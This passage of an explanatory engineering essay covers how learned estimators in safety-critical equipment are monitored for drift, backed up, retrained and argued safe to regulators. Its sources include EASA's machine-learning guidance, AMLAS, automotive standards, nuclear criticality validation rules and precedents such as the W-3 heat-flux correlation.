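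Another approach limits the chance of a false alarm over a whole period of operation instead of per reading. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) does this for learned safety checks on controllers, and the idea carries over to prediction intervals. A monitor for 90 per cent intervals can keep a running total that starts at 1, multiplying it by 2 each time an interval misses the true value and by 8/9 each time an interval contains it. If each interval has a 10 per cent chance of missing, the total stays at 1 on average, because 0.1 · 2 + 0.9 · 8/9 = 1. The chance that it ever reaches 100 is then at most 1 per cent, however long the monitor runs. If the intervals start missing half the time, the total typically reaches 100 after about 16 comparisons with true values.

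Collecting sixteen true values may take 16 seconds on a test bench with a temporary sensor. It takes about two weeks when a laboratory measures the target once a day, and 32 years if each two-year fuel cycle counts as one independent result. For remaining useful life, true values may never be available, because preventive maintenance removes components before they fail. *SteelAgent* also notes that a drop in coverage does not identify the kind of shift that caused it.

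Engineers can check for drift in the inputs without waiting for true values. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends checking for gradual shifts in the data as a whole as well as for unusual single inputs. An airline that moves a long-haul aircraft to short routes may never record an unfamiliar flight, even though the mix of flights has changed. If the estimator is less accurate on short flights, its average error will have risen. Comparing a month of inputs with the training distribution would reveal the change in the mix.

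### After the alarm

An alarm is useful only if there is still time to act on it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying, for each monitored condition, the signal, the threshold, the response, its deadline and who is responsible. If the motor is 10 K below its limit and warming by 1 K every five seconds, the monitor and controller together have 50 seconds to detect the problem and respond, so a check that averages readings over a minute would be too slow.

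A simpler backup estimator can take over. For the motor above a load of 0.7, the backup could be the physical upper limit, 49 + 200(x − 0.7). This estimate can't be too low as long as the slope limit holds, but the controller will sometimes cut power unnecessarily. Alternatively, adding a safety margin to the learned estimate gives the same protection if the margin grows with distance from the record, from 6 K at a load of 0.75 to 28.5 K at full load. The 1.1 K margin from conformal prediction would be far too small at either load.

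If the load hovers around 0.7, the system may switch repeatedly between the two estimators. Torens and colleagues cite advice to design the switching to prevent this. One way is to switch to the backup above 0.7 and return only below 0.65. They also point out that a learned component that often leaves its ODD will often be unavailable, so the backup must perform nearly as well or the system must do less.

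Reducing power can bring the equipment back to conditions in which the estimator has been accurate. It helps even when the relation has changed: if the clogged motor's load drops from 0.6 to 0.5, the estimate is still 4.5 K too low, but the true temperature rise falls from 43.2 to 30 K. Reducing power isn't always possible, since an aircraft in flight may need it. For an estimate of engine life, the equivalent is an earlier inspection.

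The last option is to ask a person. In the German design, a warning light comes on when the monitor rejects images, and a counter shows how many it has rejected in the past 30 seconds. The pilot can also check the image for people. An operator can't see the temperature of a spinning magnet, so an alarm about an estimator should come with other evidence, such as the coolant's outlet temperature or the physical limits.

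#### Retraining and checking again

If the new conditions are going to last, the engineer will want to retrain the estimator. The engineer first has to know the cause of the alarm, because an estimator retrained on data from a faulty sensor will learn to reproduce the fault. Suitable data may also be scarce, because a system that cuts power at every alarm never records the conditions that caused it. The engineer may then have to run supervised tests in those conditions with a temporary sensor.

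A retrained estimator can become less accurate in old conditions. Suppose the engineer adds measurements up to a load of 0.8 and refits the motor's straight line to loads spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.8. The new line, 120x − 34.7, has an error of 2.7 K at a load of 0.8, compared with 5.5 K for the old line. But the root-mean-square error on the original loads, from 0.4 to 0.7, rises from 0.7 to 1.1 K. The engineer therefore has to repeat the old tests as well as test on new data kept out of the retraining.

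*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* says that a detected shift can require updating the monitor, the operational design domain (ODD) and the safety case as well as the model. A monitor fitted to the old data would keep rejecting loads above 0.7, and intervals calibrated on the old line's errors would be too narrow for the new one.

The new estimator can first run alongside the old one without controlling anything, while the engineer compares both with the true values as they become available. Cycles that the old estimator completed without failure don't count as tests of the new one, but the engineer can run the new one on any recorded cycles left out of its training.

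## How is the case made to a regulator?

An applicant who wants approval for a learned estimator has to present more than test results. Regulators commonly expect a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the equipment is safe enough for a stated use. For a learned estimator, the argument needs five premises:

1. The operational design domain (ODD) contains every condition that matters.
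2. The data cover the ODD.
3. The error is acceptable between the data points, and beyond them wherever the ODD extends further than the data.
4. The system notices when it leaves the ODD.
5. The remaining error is tolerable for the function.

The argument supports its conclusion only if all five premises are true. An applicant who is 95 per cent sure of each premise may be only 75 per cent sure of all five together, because the five doubts of 5 per cent can add up to 25 per cent.

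### The five premises

Applicants usually support the claim that an ODD is complete with a review by people who know the equipment, a hazard analysis and past incident reports. But reviewers can't list a condition that none of them has thought of. If nobody expects deposits in the invented motor's cooling channel, the omission won't show up in any coverage figure. An applicant can argue that the list only has to be good enough to start with, provided that engineers keep comparing estimates with true values in service and correct the ODD when they find a gap. That argument is reasonable for a fuel-planning tool, whose early mistakes mostly cost money, but weak if the first sign of a missing parameter could be an accident.

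To support the second premise, applicants count the filled cells and compare the counts with the proportions expected in operation. A sceptical regulator will point out that the applicant chose the cells, and that wide enough cells make any record look complete. The applicant can answer by deriving the cell width from physics before looking at the data. The motor's slope limit is 200 K per unit load, so an engineer who can tolerate a change of 5 K within a cell needs cells no wider than 0.025 units of load.

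The third premise is the hardest to support. Tests on withheld cycles can't measure errors in conditions outside the record, no matter how many are run. The applicant must either add an assumption from outside the data, such as a limit on how fast the target can change, or narrow the operational design domain to conditions the data covers.

Evidence for the fourth premise comes from running the monitor in conditions deliberately chosen outside the ODD. But a monitor that reads only the estimator's inputs would not detect the clogged motor. Measuring the coolant's outlet temperature as well would allow it to detect deposits, though perhaps not other hidden changes. The monitor then becomes part of the safety case, so the applicant also has to show that it works.

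For the last premise, the applicant has to show how large each error must be to cause harm, how often errors that large occur, and what else would prevent the harm. Tests alone rarely establish a low failure rate, since even 59 cycles without a failure only put it below 5 per cent. The best response is to rely less on the estimator, for example by adding a margin or an independent cut-off. The evidence for these safeguards doesn't depend on how the estimator behaves in new conditions. However, an estimator whose errors hardly matter usually brings a smaller benefit.

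Shrinking the ODD has a similar drawback. If the operator restricts the motor's estimator to loads between 0.4 and 0.7, the second and third premises become much easier to defend. But a motor that runs above 0.7 for a third of the time will use the backup during that time.

### What EASA asks for

EASA published Issue 2 of its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or act under their supervision (Level 2). Machine learning needs separate guidance because aviation software standards, such as DO-178, check code against written requirements, whereas a model learns its behaviour from data. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* calls the existing standards insufficient for this reason.

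EASA's objectives correspond closely to the five premises.

| Premise | Objectives | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|---|
| The ODD is complete | DA-03, DA-07 | Define the ODD's parameters, and have experts review them, their ranges and their interdependencies |
| The data cover it | DA-04, DM-07, DM-08 | Set and verify requirements for completeness and representativeness, and confirm "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set" |
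| The error is acceptable | LM-04, LM-14, LM-16 | "Provide quantifiable generalisation bounds", verify them on test data, and evaluate performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters" |
| The system notices when it leaves | EXP-05 to EXP-07 | Monitor the inputs' ranges and distribution, the outputs, and the confidence in the outputs |
| The remaining error is tolerable | LM-09 | Measure performance on test data and feed the result into the safety assessment |

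For most objectives, EASA also describes "anticipated means of compliance", the kind of evidence it expects to accept. One way to assess whether the data are complete is to divide the input space into boxes and count the data points in each. EASA acknowledges that such assessments usually need extensive expert judgement. To assess whether the data are representative, it wants applicants to set requirements for their statistical methods before choosing the methods, so that they avoid justifying a result afterwards.

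The ODD of the learned component can be narrower than the operating domain of the whole system. In exceptional cases, it can also be wider in some parameters, if that improves the model. For the motor, this would mean collecting test-bench data up to a load of 1.1, so that full load is no longer at the edge of the data.

Two of the means of compliance are weaker than they look. Checking all pairs of parameters can miss a gap that involves three or more. The requirement for independent test data is also weak. For safety-related applications, EASA explains independence as having no data point in common with the training data, so near-identical rows from the same cycle can still be split between the two sets. For low-criticality applications, EASA would consider allowing some shared data. An applicant with cyclic equipment should therefore hold out whole cycles for testing, whether or not EASA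 requires it.

#### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound limits the gap between the error measured in development and the expected error in operation. As an example, EASA gives a classical bound from statistical learning theory:

gap < √( (d · log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n ).

Here n is the number of training examples, d measures how flexible the model type is, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. Suppose an estimator exceeds its tolerance on 2 per cent of a million independent training rows, with d = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. Under the bound, the gap between the training and service rates could be as large as 23 percentage points, so the estimator could exceed its tolerance 25 per cent of the time in service. Reducing the gap to one point would take about 1.2 billion independent rows.

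EASA acknowledges that bounds based on a model's complexity are often too loose for large networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of data. It suggests using bounds based on test data instead, which don't depend on complexity. The simplest, Hoeffding's inequality, limits the gap between measured and true error rates to √(log(1/δ)/(2n)) for n independent tests, with confidence 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, a gap of one percentage point takes about 15,000 tests, and with 11 fuel cycles the gap is 37 points. Both kinds of bound assume that operating conditions resemble those in the data, so neither covers a new fuel design.

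EASA commissioned research on these problems from the MLEAP consortium, made up of Airbus Protect and two other French organisations, LNE and Numalis. In the executive summary of its final report (2024), the consortium describes tests on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding aircraft damage in images, and avoiding collisions between drones. Some generalisation bounds were precise enough to be useful for moderately sized networks, but the bounds were inconclusive for deep networks.

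The consortium also identified more than 15 factors that affect the completeness and representativeness of data. No method it tried could isolate even a subset of them, and every method needed expert interpretation. None of the three tasks involves estimating a hidden physical quantity from sensor readings. The collision-avoidance network, for example, imitates a lookup table, so a tester can look up the right answer in the table.

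#### Limits on what EASA will accept

In aviation, each item of software or hardware has a development assurance level, from A for items whose failure could be catastrophic down to E for those with no safety effect. EASA will at first accept models trained on labelled data, but only if the learned component contains no item at level A or B. It will not accept a model that keeps learning in service.

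Designers can often justify a lower assurance level for one item by adding an independent second one, but EASA rules out such reductions for items inside a learned component. Together, the two limits seem to prevent an applicant from putting a learned estimator into a level A function simply by adding a conventional backup.

An approval also doesn't automatically carry over to a new site. If an applicant wants to use an approved model at another airport, for example, EASA expects them to provide new data that reflect the changed operational design domain, provide new generalisation bounds and verify the model again. This is sensible given that the intervals from Hydro-Québec's turbine-generator sensor became unreliable on a second machine of the same design.

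If an estimator learns from a simulation, EASA asks the applicant to document the simulation's accuracy as well. EASA describes the learned model as "another step away from reality". The test data may come entirely from the simulation, so testing the estimator can't replace evidence that the simulation is accurate.

In a paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests that a tool may not need qualification if its outputs are fully and independently verified. If people rely on an output in a safety-related activity without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. An estimator used to plan maintenance may or may not need qualification, depending on whether a mechanic inspects the engine before the predicted date.

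### What is binding?

The objectives in Issue 2 are not law, and EASA states that the document is not definitive guidance. But EASA can refer to the document when it sets the terms of an individual certification project, so an applicant can't safely ignore it.

EASA's first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, contain detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. They respond to the European Union's AI Act, which affects aviation through an article amending the basic aviation regulation. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to individual parts of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) gave 2026 as the expected date, but AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (September 2026) still described the proposal as a future step.

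EASA (2026) has released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that act with little or no human supervision (Level 3). These additions matter less for most learned estimators, which engineers train on labelled data and then leave unchanged.

Industry is writing its own standard, ED-324/ARP6983, through the European body EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE. Fateh Kaakai co-chairs the working group, and his classification of data points into categories such as edge cases, corner cases and novelties also appears in EASA's guidance. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives the end of December, with the supporting information and worked use cases to follow in June 2027.

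| Document | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, but many duties for AI in regulated products apply only from August 2028 |
| Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Guidance |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance; comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rules of 10 November 2025; comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September |
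| Second proposal | Not yet published as of September |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft industry standard |

Similar requirements are coming for industrial machinery. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) reports that the Commission must write the relevant AI Act requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply from 2 August 2028. The amendments also clarify that AI is a safety component if its failure could endanger health and safety, but not if it is used only to optimise performance or control quality. An estimator that only saves electricity would therefore avoid the stricter duties, but one that keeps a press from overheating and injuring its operator probably would not.

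*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's library, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

Some pilots want a stricter condition than any of these documents sets. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the pilots' association ECA, which considers systems unsuitable if people can't understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Such understanding helps engineers investigate failures and find mistakes, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy in new conditions. For example, the motor's straight line is easy to follow, but its estimate is 19.5 K too low at full load.

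### AMLAS and the road-vehicle standards

EASA lists objectives but leaves the applicant to assemble the argument. In 2021, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published a template for that argument, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS). AMLAS has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, model learning, verification and deployment. At each stage, the developer fills in a diagram that links a claim to its context and evidence.

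AMLAS starts from safety requirements produced by a hazard analysis of the whole system. Much of the work on the fifth premise, whether the remaining error is tolerable, therefore happens before AMLAS begins. Its data requirements cover relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, and it requires the verification data to be kept from the model's developers. AMLAS is voluntary and sets no numerical thresholds. A developer could fill in every diagram with weak evidence, but the diagrams make it easier for a reviewer to find the weak point.

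For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults, such as a broken wire or a software bug. A learned estimator can cause a hazard when nothing is broken, as the straight line does at full load. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this kind of hazard. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The developer has to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and search for the unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable.

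Engineers can use recorded trips to estimate the chance of meeting a new kind of condition. The standard Good-Turing estimate is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of trips. If 1,000 independent trips include eight kinds of condition that occurred only once, there is about a 0.8 per cent chance that the next trip will include a new kind. A low estimate gives some support to the premise that the ODD is complete. However, the method counts only differences that the engineers can recognise in the recordings, and it assumes that the vehicle's use doesn't change.

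ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adapts both standards to AI. It adds requirements for managing datasets, monitoring after release, and making an explicit safety argument. It is a publicly available specification, which is less formal than a full international standard. All three documents are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

### The nuclear area of applicability

Nuclear criticality safety has an older and more precise rule for using a calculation beyond the evidence that supports it. The field aims to prevent accidental chain reactions when people store or handle nuclear fuel. Engineers calculate the multiplication factor k, the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous one. A chain reaction sustains itself when k reaches 1.

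The American standards ANSI/ANS-8.1 and ANSI/ANS-8.24 require engineers to validate the calculation against experiments in which the true k is known. The materials, shapes and neutron energies covered by these experiments define its area of applicability. A guide prepared for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2001, NUREG/CR-6698, sets the highest permitted value as

k_max = 1 + bias − uncertainty of the bias − minimum margin − extra margin outside the area.

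If a program calculates an average k of 0.995 for experiments in which the true value is 1, the bias is −0.005. With an uncertainty of 0.010 and a minimum margin of 0.05, the limit is 0.935. If the planned storage lies slightly outside the area, an extra margin of 0.01 lowers the limit to 0.925. The guide does not allow a higher limit when the program overestimates k. The standards are voluntary, but an operator that commits to them in its licence must follow them.

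To justify going outside the area, the engineer can follow a trend in the bias, for example as enrichment rises. For a large extension, ANSI/ANS-8.1 recommends supplementing the calculation with other methods. Extending beyond the area is reasonable because the program solves the same equations with the same nuclear data inside and outside it, and much of the program's error comes from errors in those data. Engineers can calculate how far a planned storage arrangement and an experiment depend on the same data, so an experiment can be good evidence about an arrangement that looks quite different.

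#### Does the rule transfer?

The first half of the rule is easy to apply to a learned estimator. The applicant states the operating region in which tests have shown acceptable errors, and the system doesn't use the estimator outside it. The region has to be defined by combinations of inputs as well as by the range of each input, or it will include untested combinations such as the motor's slow pump at high load.

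The second half doesn't transfer to a model without a physical form. Such a model's errors outside the data needn't be related to its errors inside it, and fitting the model removes the trends an engineer would need to see. For example, fitting the motor's straight line by least squares leaves no straight-line trend in the errors on the data used for the fit, so extending that trend to full load gives a correction of zero.

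Testing on held-out conditions helps a little in estimating the error at full load. If the engineer fits the line only to loads below 0.6, its error rises from 0.7 K at a load of 0.6 to 3.7 K at 0.7. Extrapolating that increase linearly gives an error of 12.7 K at full load. The line's true error there is 24.7 K, so the extrapolation correctly predicts that the error grows but gives only about half its size.

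The extra margin therefore has to come from outside the record. The physical limit on the motor's slope gave a margin of 28.5 K at full load for the original line, enough to cover its error of 19.5 K. With a hybrid model, the system can instead switch off the learned correction outside its area and use the physical model alone, with a margin based on that model's validation. This works only if the engineer has good reason to believe that the physics still holds there.

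### What have regulators approved?

There seems to be no public record of a neural network being approved as the only source of an estimate that a safety-critical function depends on, at least in aviation, nuclear power, batteries, vehicles or industrial machinery. For cars and batteries, the missing record is weaker evidence that none has been approved, because a maker may assess a component such as a magnet-temperature estimator itself and never publish the result.

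EASA's concept paper applies its guidance to several example uses, including predictions of how fast aircraft climb and descend and corrosion inspections based on an aircraft's flight history. These examples are not approvals. Blue Wave's tools for boiling-water reactors are in commercial use, but a planning error should still show up in the plant's core monitoring system.

Regulators have approved larger systems that contain learned components. In December 2021, Germany's vehicle authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which drives the car in motorway traffic and relies partly on learned perception. The authority granted the approval under UN Regulation 157, which requires an audit of the manufacturer's safety documents as well as track and road tests. The approval limited the system to 60 kilometres per hour and required the driver to be ready to take over. It covered the complete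 function, including several kinds of sensor and a fallback, so it doesn't show that any single learned estimate was reliable enough alone.

Regulators approved some learned estimators for safety-critical use decades ago, if the term covers any model fitted to data. Tong developed Westinghouse's W-3 formula in the 1960s to estimate the critical heat flux of a fuel rod. Its form comes largely from fitting measurements, not from a theory of boiling. American reactor operators have used it in the safety analyses that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews.

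The restrictions resemble the criticality rule. The formula applies only within stated ranges of pressure, flow, steam content and channel size. The estimated critical heat flux must also be at least 1.30 times the actual heat flux. This margin is meant to give 95 per cent confidence that a rod at the limit has at least a 95 per cent chance of staying below its critical heat flux. The required factor rises to 1.45 for pressures between about 34 and 69 bar, which are below the usual range.

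W-3 had two advantages over most learned estimators. Engineers could measure the target on a test rig at whatever pressure and flow they chose, so they didn't depend on data from past operation. The formula also has few enough inputs for a reviewer to plot how it behaves across its whole range. Kaizer and colleagues at the commission later set out a generic safety case for such models in *Credibility Assessment Framework for Critical Boiling Transition Models* (2019). It includes checks on whether the validation data are spread across the range of use and whether the model errs in the unsafe direction in any part of that range.

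Developers of a neural network for critical heat flux could try to meet the same checks. The networks that Furlong and colleagues trained on single tubes would not yet meet them for rod bundles, where even the best hybrid often had large errors. Their developers could add measurements from some bundles to the training data and test on others. Developers of an estimator of remaining engine life could not do this as quickly, because each measurement of remaining life requires an engine to wear out.
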